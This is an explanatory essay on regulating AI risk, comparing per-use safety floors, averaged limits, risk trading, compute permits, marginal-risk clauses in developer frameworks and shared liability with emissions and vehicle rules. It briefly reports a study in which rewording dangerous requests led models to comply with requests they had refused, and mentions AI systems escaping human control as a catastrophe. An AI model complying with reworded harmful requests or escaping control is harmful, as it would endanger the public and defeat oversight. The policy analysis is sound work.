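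The Act also gives approved researchers access to some of the companies' internal data. But it doesn't set a maximum error rate, and each company chooses its own auditor. The Act applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a platform or a search engine. Its main lesson for AI is that a regulator can require separate figures for each group without first deciding whether to allow averaging.

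### Whether a test can certify safety

Regulators could test AI systems before release instead of waiting for real harms. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard tests, known as benchmarks, can't certify that a model will be safe in new conditions. It contrasts them with car crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of crashes, so they can infer that a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometers an hour should also withstand one at 60. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model answers as it does. When the researchers made small changes to the wording or format of dangerous requests, some models complied with requests they had otherwise refused.

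If they are right, a million successful test sessions are evidence only about similar sessions. The 3/*p* rule has the same limitation, since it assumes the sessions are a random sample of those the regulator cares about. Driving data are also limited in this way, since Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026).

Stanovsky and colleagues would require human oversight of high-risk uses and audit how systems perform in the real world. They argue convincingly against treating a good test score as proof of safety, but testing is still useful because a bad score reveals a real weakness. The models they tested were also fairly small, and larger ones may be more consistent. But real-world audits alert the regulator to a failure only after someone has encountered it. This delay affects both floors and averages, though an average also requires a forecast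 of how much people will use each product.

### When the penalty disappears

A measurable limit still needs a penalty, and governments often come under pressure to reduce that penalty. In July 2025, the US Congress cut the penalty for carmakers that miss their required fuel-economy average to zero. Before then, a carmaker owed up to $17 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short, so a company that sold a million cars and missed by one mile per gallon would have owed up to $170 million.

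Supporters of the cut argued that the penalties raised car prices and punished companies for building the vehicles their customers wanted. That is a reasonable argument for looser standards, but Congress left the standards in force and removed the penalties for missing them. This favored carmakers that had spent little on compliance over those that had spent a lot. The change also covered earlier model years for which NHTSA had not yet told a company what it owed. NHTSA took this to mean every model year from 2022 on, so carmakers escaped penalties for cars they had sold about three years earlier.

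The EU delayed checking whether carmakers had met their carbon dioxide targets but kept the penalty for missing them. Carmakers' new cars had to emit 15% less carbon dioxide on average in 2025 than in 2021, and a company that missed its target would owe €95 per car for each gram per kilometer above it. At the start of 2025, carmakers were on average about 10 grams above their targets. A company that far over with a million sales would owe €950 million. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lets each company meet the target on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027. Companies also have until the end of 2027 to form a pool with a rival for 2025, when they will know how much help they need.

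Supporters of the change argued that carmakers faced rapid technological change and growing competition, and that the target would stay the same. A company that missed it in one year would have to beat it in another. The European Parliament approved the change by 458 votes to 101 (European Parliament, *CO2 emissions*, 2025).

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, objects that the change in effect delays the target. Its *An amendment to the CO2 standards for new passenger cars and vans* (2025) estimates that cars sold from 2025 to 2029 will emit 26 to 51 million more tons of carbon dioxide over their lifetimes. This can happen even if every company meets its three-year average. Suppose a carmaker preparing for the much stricter 2030 target would have averaged 94 grams in 2025, 91 in 2026 and 88 in 2027. If its target is 94 each year, it can now emit 99, 94 and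 89 and still comply. The carmaker gets credit for later improvements that aren't additional, because it would have made them anyway.

Governments weaken minimum standards too, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses. But a fine usually isn't the only penalty for missing a minimum standard. In the US, a manufacturer generally can't get the certificate it needs to sell a truck engine that exceeds its emission limit, so the sales ban would remain even if the fine were abolished. Missing a fuel-economy average, by contrast, never made any car illegal to sell, so carmakers faced little other penalty once Congress had removed the fine.

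### What an injured person can prove

When a developer fails to meet a required average, the whole firm is in breach, but no single product is. Any fine normally goes to the government rather than to the people harmed. The regulator also learns of the breach late, because it needs figures for every use over the whole period. In the sulfur dioxide market, it finds out a few months after the year ends. Under the EU's new rule for cars, nobody will know until at least 2028 whether a company complied for 2025. A regulator can often identify a breach of a per-use floor sooner, at least when the use is large or misses the floor by a wide margin, and can then suspend that use alone.

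An injured person who sues generally has to prove that the breach caused her injury. Suppose the triage service harms a patient while the developer's average is 3.8 per million and the legal limit is 3. The developer can reply that it would have complied by preventing 800 harms in general questions, where doing so was cheapest. Triage would have been just as dangerous, so on this argument the breach did not cause her injury. She could still sue over a careless error in her own case, but showing that the developer exceeded the limit would hardly help her.

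If the law instead set a floor of 3 for triage, compliance would have prevented 197 of every 200 triage harms. American civil courts usually ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the injury, and 98.5% is far above that threshold. Some judges would want evidence about her particular case as well as statistics. Courts also tend to give a safety rule more weight when it was meant to protect people like the plaintiff, which is easier to show for a triage standard than for a company-wide average.

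A backstop limit of 150 harms per million would help an injured triage patient less. If triage caused 200, compliance would have avoided only 50 of them, so the chance that the breach caused her injury is 25%. If she had to show that the breach more likely than not caused it, she would lose unless triage caused more than 300 harms per million, twice the limit. Many American states let patients claim part of their loss when a doctor's mistake reduced their chance of recovery. An AI law could similarly give each injured triage patient a quarter of her losses. The developer would then pay for about as much harm as its breach caused, even though nobody could tell which patients it had injured.

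## Whether catastrophic risk can be averaged across developers

Many researchers and developers fear that AI could help someone cause a pandemic, or that a system could escape human control, and that either event could harm almost everyone. Like the damage from carbon dioxide, the damage from such an event doesn't depend on who causes it. The hot spot objection, which is strong against trading a toxic chemical, is therefore weak here.

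The resemblance holds only for the largest catastrophes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a California law as a benchmark. Under that law, a catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cut off one city's power in winter could exceed that threshold, and its victims would all live in that city.

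### The same total from different developers

Suppose ten developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.996%. If instead one developer's risk is 0.55% and the other nine have a risk of 0.05% each, the chance is 0.997%. The public is in almost the same danger in both cases, although in the second the worst developer is eleven times as dangerous as each of the others.

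This arithmetic is a strong argument for an aggregate target. A limit on each developer doesn't control the total risk. If every developer stays at 0.1% but their number doubles to twenty, the total rises to about 2%. A cap on the total would prevent that, and trading under the cap could direct effort to the developers that can reduce risk most cheaply.

But developers can trade risk only if it can be measured. Of Weisbach's five conditions for trading, catastrophic risk meets the one about mixing but fails the one about measurability. To show with 95% confidence that the average risk is below 0.1% a year, a regulator would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years with ten developers. A shorter record is weak evidence of low risk, because even the developer at 0.55% a year has about a 95% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe.

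A regulator also cannot correct a mistake afterwards, because no fine or later credit could repair a catastrophe that killed most people. Borrowing from future years is especially dangerous. A developer might accept a 1% risk this year and promise to have none for the next nine, the same total as 0.1% a year for ten years. The public would bear the whole risk before anyone knew whether the developer would keep its promise.

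### When failures share a cause

The calculation also assumes that developers fail independently of one another. This is doubtful because they use similar training methods and safety tests, and language models already make the same errors more often than they would by chance.

At the extreme, all ten developers might rely on the same safety method, which has a 0.1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then 0.1%, compared with about 1% if the risks were independent. But two or more developers would fail in the same year once in 1,000 years, compared with about once in 22,000 years if the risks were independent. Independent risks are therefore worse if one failure is enough to destroy civilization, but the shared method is worse if the world could survive one failure with help from the nine AI systems that still worked.

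A shared flaw also makes credits unreliable. Suppose one developer fixes the flaw and sells a credit for its 0.1% reduction in risk. The chance of a catastrophe is still 0.1%, because the other nine developers still have the flaw. If the buyer uses the credit to take on a separate 0.1% risk, the total risk roughly doubles, even though the regulator's accounts show no change.

Developers can also make the same measurement error. If all ten used the same test and it missed a serious danger, each might report a risk of 0.1% when the true figure was 2%. Their combined risk would be about 18%, but no one could tell from the reports. If each used a different test, a surprising result from one might expose a mistake in the others.

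### Adding up expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to put companies' safety thresholds on a common scale. For each way that criminals could misuse an AI model, they multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They add up the results, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and then adjust the total for how widely the developer releases the model.

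Anterola and colleagues illustrate the method with cyberattacks. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. They stress that many of their inputs are only illustrative, and their estimate leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders. It also assumes that existing cybercrime causes $500 billion of harm a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

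A cap on total expected harm could allow the risk of a catastrophic attack to rise. Almost three-quarters of the $68 billion in expected harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, and about $18 billion comes from more skilled attackers. A developer could let the harm from skilled attackers double if it cut the harm from common crimes by 37%. The total would stay the same, but an attack that disabled a power grid might become much more likely. The calculation also treats the routes to harm as separate, although passwords stolen in one crime can make another possible.

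Anterola and colleagues would require every company to meet a common minimum, measured in a shared way, rather than allow such trades. Any company could set a stricter minimum. For cyber risk, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

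The main reason for a common minimum is that one company's precautions achieve less if its rivals don't take similar ones. Companies also feel pressure to match a rival's weaker rules. But no agency can yet enforce such a minimum. The California law penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a standard that applies to all developers.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number. An attacker must complete a chain of stages, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If AI raised the chance at one stage from 50% to 100%, the overall chance would double, but raising it from 1% to 10% at another stage would multiply the overall chance by ten. Most existing tests measure knowledge, while the hardest stages probably depend on physical work and practical skill. There are also too few real attacks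 to check the estimates against.

AI that speeds up AI research poses a different problem, because nobody can list all the ways it might lead to harm. Anterola and colleagues would measure the pace of progress instead. A company would cross the threshold if, for three months, its models improved at least five times faster than the earlier trend.

### Limits on risk in other industries

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A *risk threshold* limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, that would require extra safeguards if a model had it. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle but too hard to apply on their own, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help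 set capability thresholds.

They also worry that a company facing a risk threshold would have a reason to produce low estimates. Trading would make this worse, since a company could sell the difference between a low estimate and its limit. As one safeguard, they suggest asking separate experts about each step toward a disaster, so that no single expert can steer the final estimate.

Other industries allow some risks to offset others. American rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast waves. In 2016 regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch company can now accept more danger from debris if it reduces the danger from toxic gas, but it can't use another company's safer rocket to justify its own.

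Some regulators also treat a rare large accident as worse than frequent small ones, even when the expected deaths are equal. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. A hundredfold increase in deaths therefore reduces the permitted chance ten-thousandfold. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from offsetting a higher chance of mass death with fewer small accidents. For an accident that killed a million people, however, the same formula would allow a chance of 1 in a quadrillion per year, which no developer could show it had met. Aircraft regulators face a milder version of this problem when they divide the total permitted risk among possible failures, but they have long experience with similar machines.

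### Permits for computing power

Another approach is to trade *compute*, the computing power used to train AI, which is easier to count. Christoph proposes permits for it in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026). A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes and cap the compute available for them. Developers would buy permits and could trade them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and one with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of compute. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules.

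Suppose a careful developer needs half a permit for each unit of compute and a careless one needs two. A hundred permits would then cover 200 units at the careful company or 50 at the careless one. If each unit at the careless company is four times as dangerous, moving permits between them leaves the total risk unchanged. But if each unit is twenty times as dangerous, selling those hundred permits to the careless company multiplies the risk they allow by five. The system therefore still depends on accurate risk estimates, though it was supposed to make them less important.

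Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes run. Developers might split their work into smaller runs to avoid the rules, and governments might use the monitoring system to spy on private companies. Christoph still thinks imperfect prices are better than none, and points out that the EU's carbon market began with too many permits and regulators later tightened the cap.

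Compute may be harder to count than carbon dioxide. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a total should include failed training runs, or the computing power used to create training data. Training compute is also an unreliable guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, partly because it took more time over each answer. A cap on training compute would therefore limit only one of the ways to make AI more capable.

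In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a market with a different purpose, which is to get companies to use less computing power to run AI. This would reduce carbon emissions and help universities and smaller firms compete. They suggest it would also make advanced AI safer by spreading control over it more widely. But if more companies could afford to build dangerous systems, there might be more possible sources of catastrophe.

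### Comparing a model with its rivals

Developers already take one another's risks into account, without trading them, when they assess a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what already exists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, says OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

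This wording dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after the Hugging Face breach, so the clause may change. The April 2025 version also instructs OpenAI's safety reviewers to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. That instruction doesn't require a public announcement.

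The case for such clauses is that a safeguard may achieve nothing if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's unprotected model already gives hackers everything they need, OpenAI's refusals won't stop them, but may turn away a hospital's security team testing its own network. This reasoning works only when one model can substitute for another. If two companies each build a system that might escape human control, the second system adds to the danger, however careless the first company was.

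The main objection is that each company can use the risk from others to justify adding its own. Suppose the existing risk is 1% a year and a rule lets each new release increase it by a tenth of its current level. After ten releases, the risk is 2.6% a year, even though every company has complied. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the risks they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

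OpenAI's conditions limit this problem but don't remove it. If the rival blocks 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 99% to blocking 51% and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent such a large change, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

A fixed baseline would help. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's careless release in 2026 doesn't change the comparison. Companies could also report both the total risk and their own contribution to it. Anthropic's regular risk reports assess both, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which lets the company warn that the industry as a whole has become too dangerous. OpenAI has since called for shared thresholds that no developer could pass without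 showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be.

### Reducing total risk without trading it

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate whole companies instead of particular models or uses. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. The rules could cover dangers that a test of one model would miss, such as an employee sabotaging security systems. They could also cover combinations of models. A model that can act independently but lacks dangerous biological knowledge might be combined with a weaker model that has the knowledge but can't act on it. Together they could be much more dangerous than either alone.

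Assessing a whole company in this way doesn't mean letting good results in one part offset bad results in another. It also doesn't cap the industry's total risk. If the number of companies grew from ten to twenty and each took the same precautions, the total risk could double. The rules in the example also wouldn't cover a company that spent $900 million.

Shared liability gives companies a reason to care about that total. A developer can't pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making other developers pay the rest. If a company with $100 billion caused $400 billion of damage, its competitors would owe $300 billion between them. A competitor responsible for a fifth of that would owe $60 billion, so it would have a good reason to check what its rivals are doing.

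This scheme differs from trading because nobody buys permission to take more risk. It could still make a company less careful if it expects others to pay for its mistakes, so the simplest version would require the company at fault to spend everything it has before the others pay. Riskier companies would also owe a larger share of other companies' damages. But Friedman's suggested measures of risk include computing power, model size and revenue, and a developer that doubled its spending on safety without changing these would owe just as much as before. The scheme also depends on a court finding the first company liable, and some disasters would cost more than the industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

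Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, would bring in money from investors. Investors put money into a fund and receive high annual payments, but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI, with developers paying more if they do worse on an independent safety index. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of an estimated $350 million to $500 million. Even the larger amount is only 0.4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman puts at $125 billion. The plan's supporters expect the market to grow, perhaps to $5 billion.

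The design of the payout affects developers' incentive to be careful. Courts could decide which company was responsible, but that might take years. A fund that paid whenever industry-wide losses passed a certain level would avoid arguments about blame, but every developer would share the cost of one company's carelessness. The safety index is supposed to restore some of that incentive.

That incentive would initially be small. On the plan's lower pricing assumption, a company with $100 million of cover and a 2% expected annual loss would pay $10 million a year. If the company's expected loss under the index doubled to 4%, it would pay $20 million. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, the extra $10 million is 1% of that budget. A much larger market would increase the penalty for carelessness, but payouts would not help if a catastrophe left nobody to compensate.
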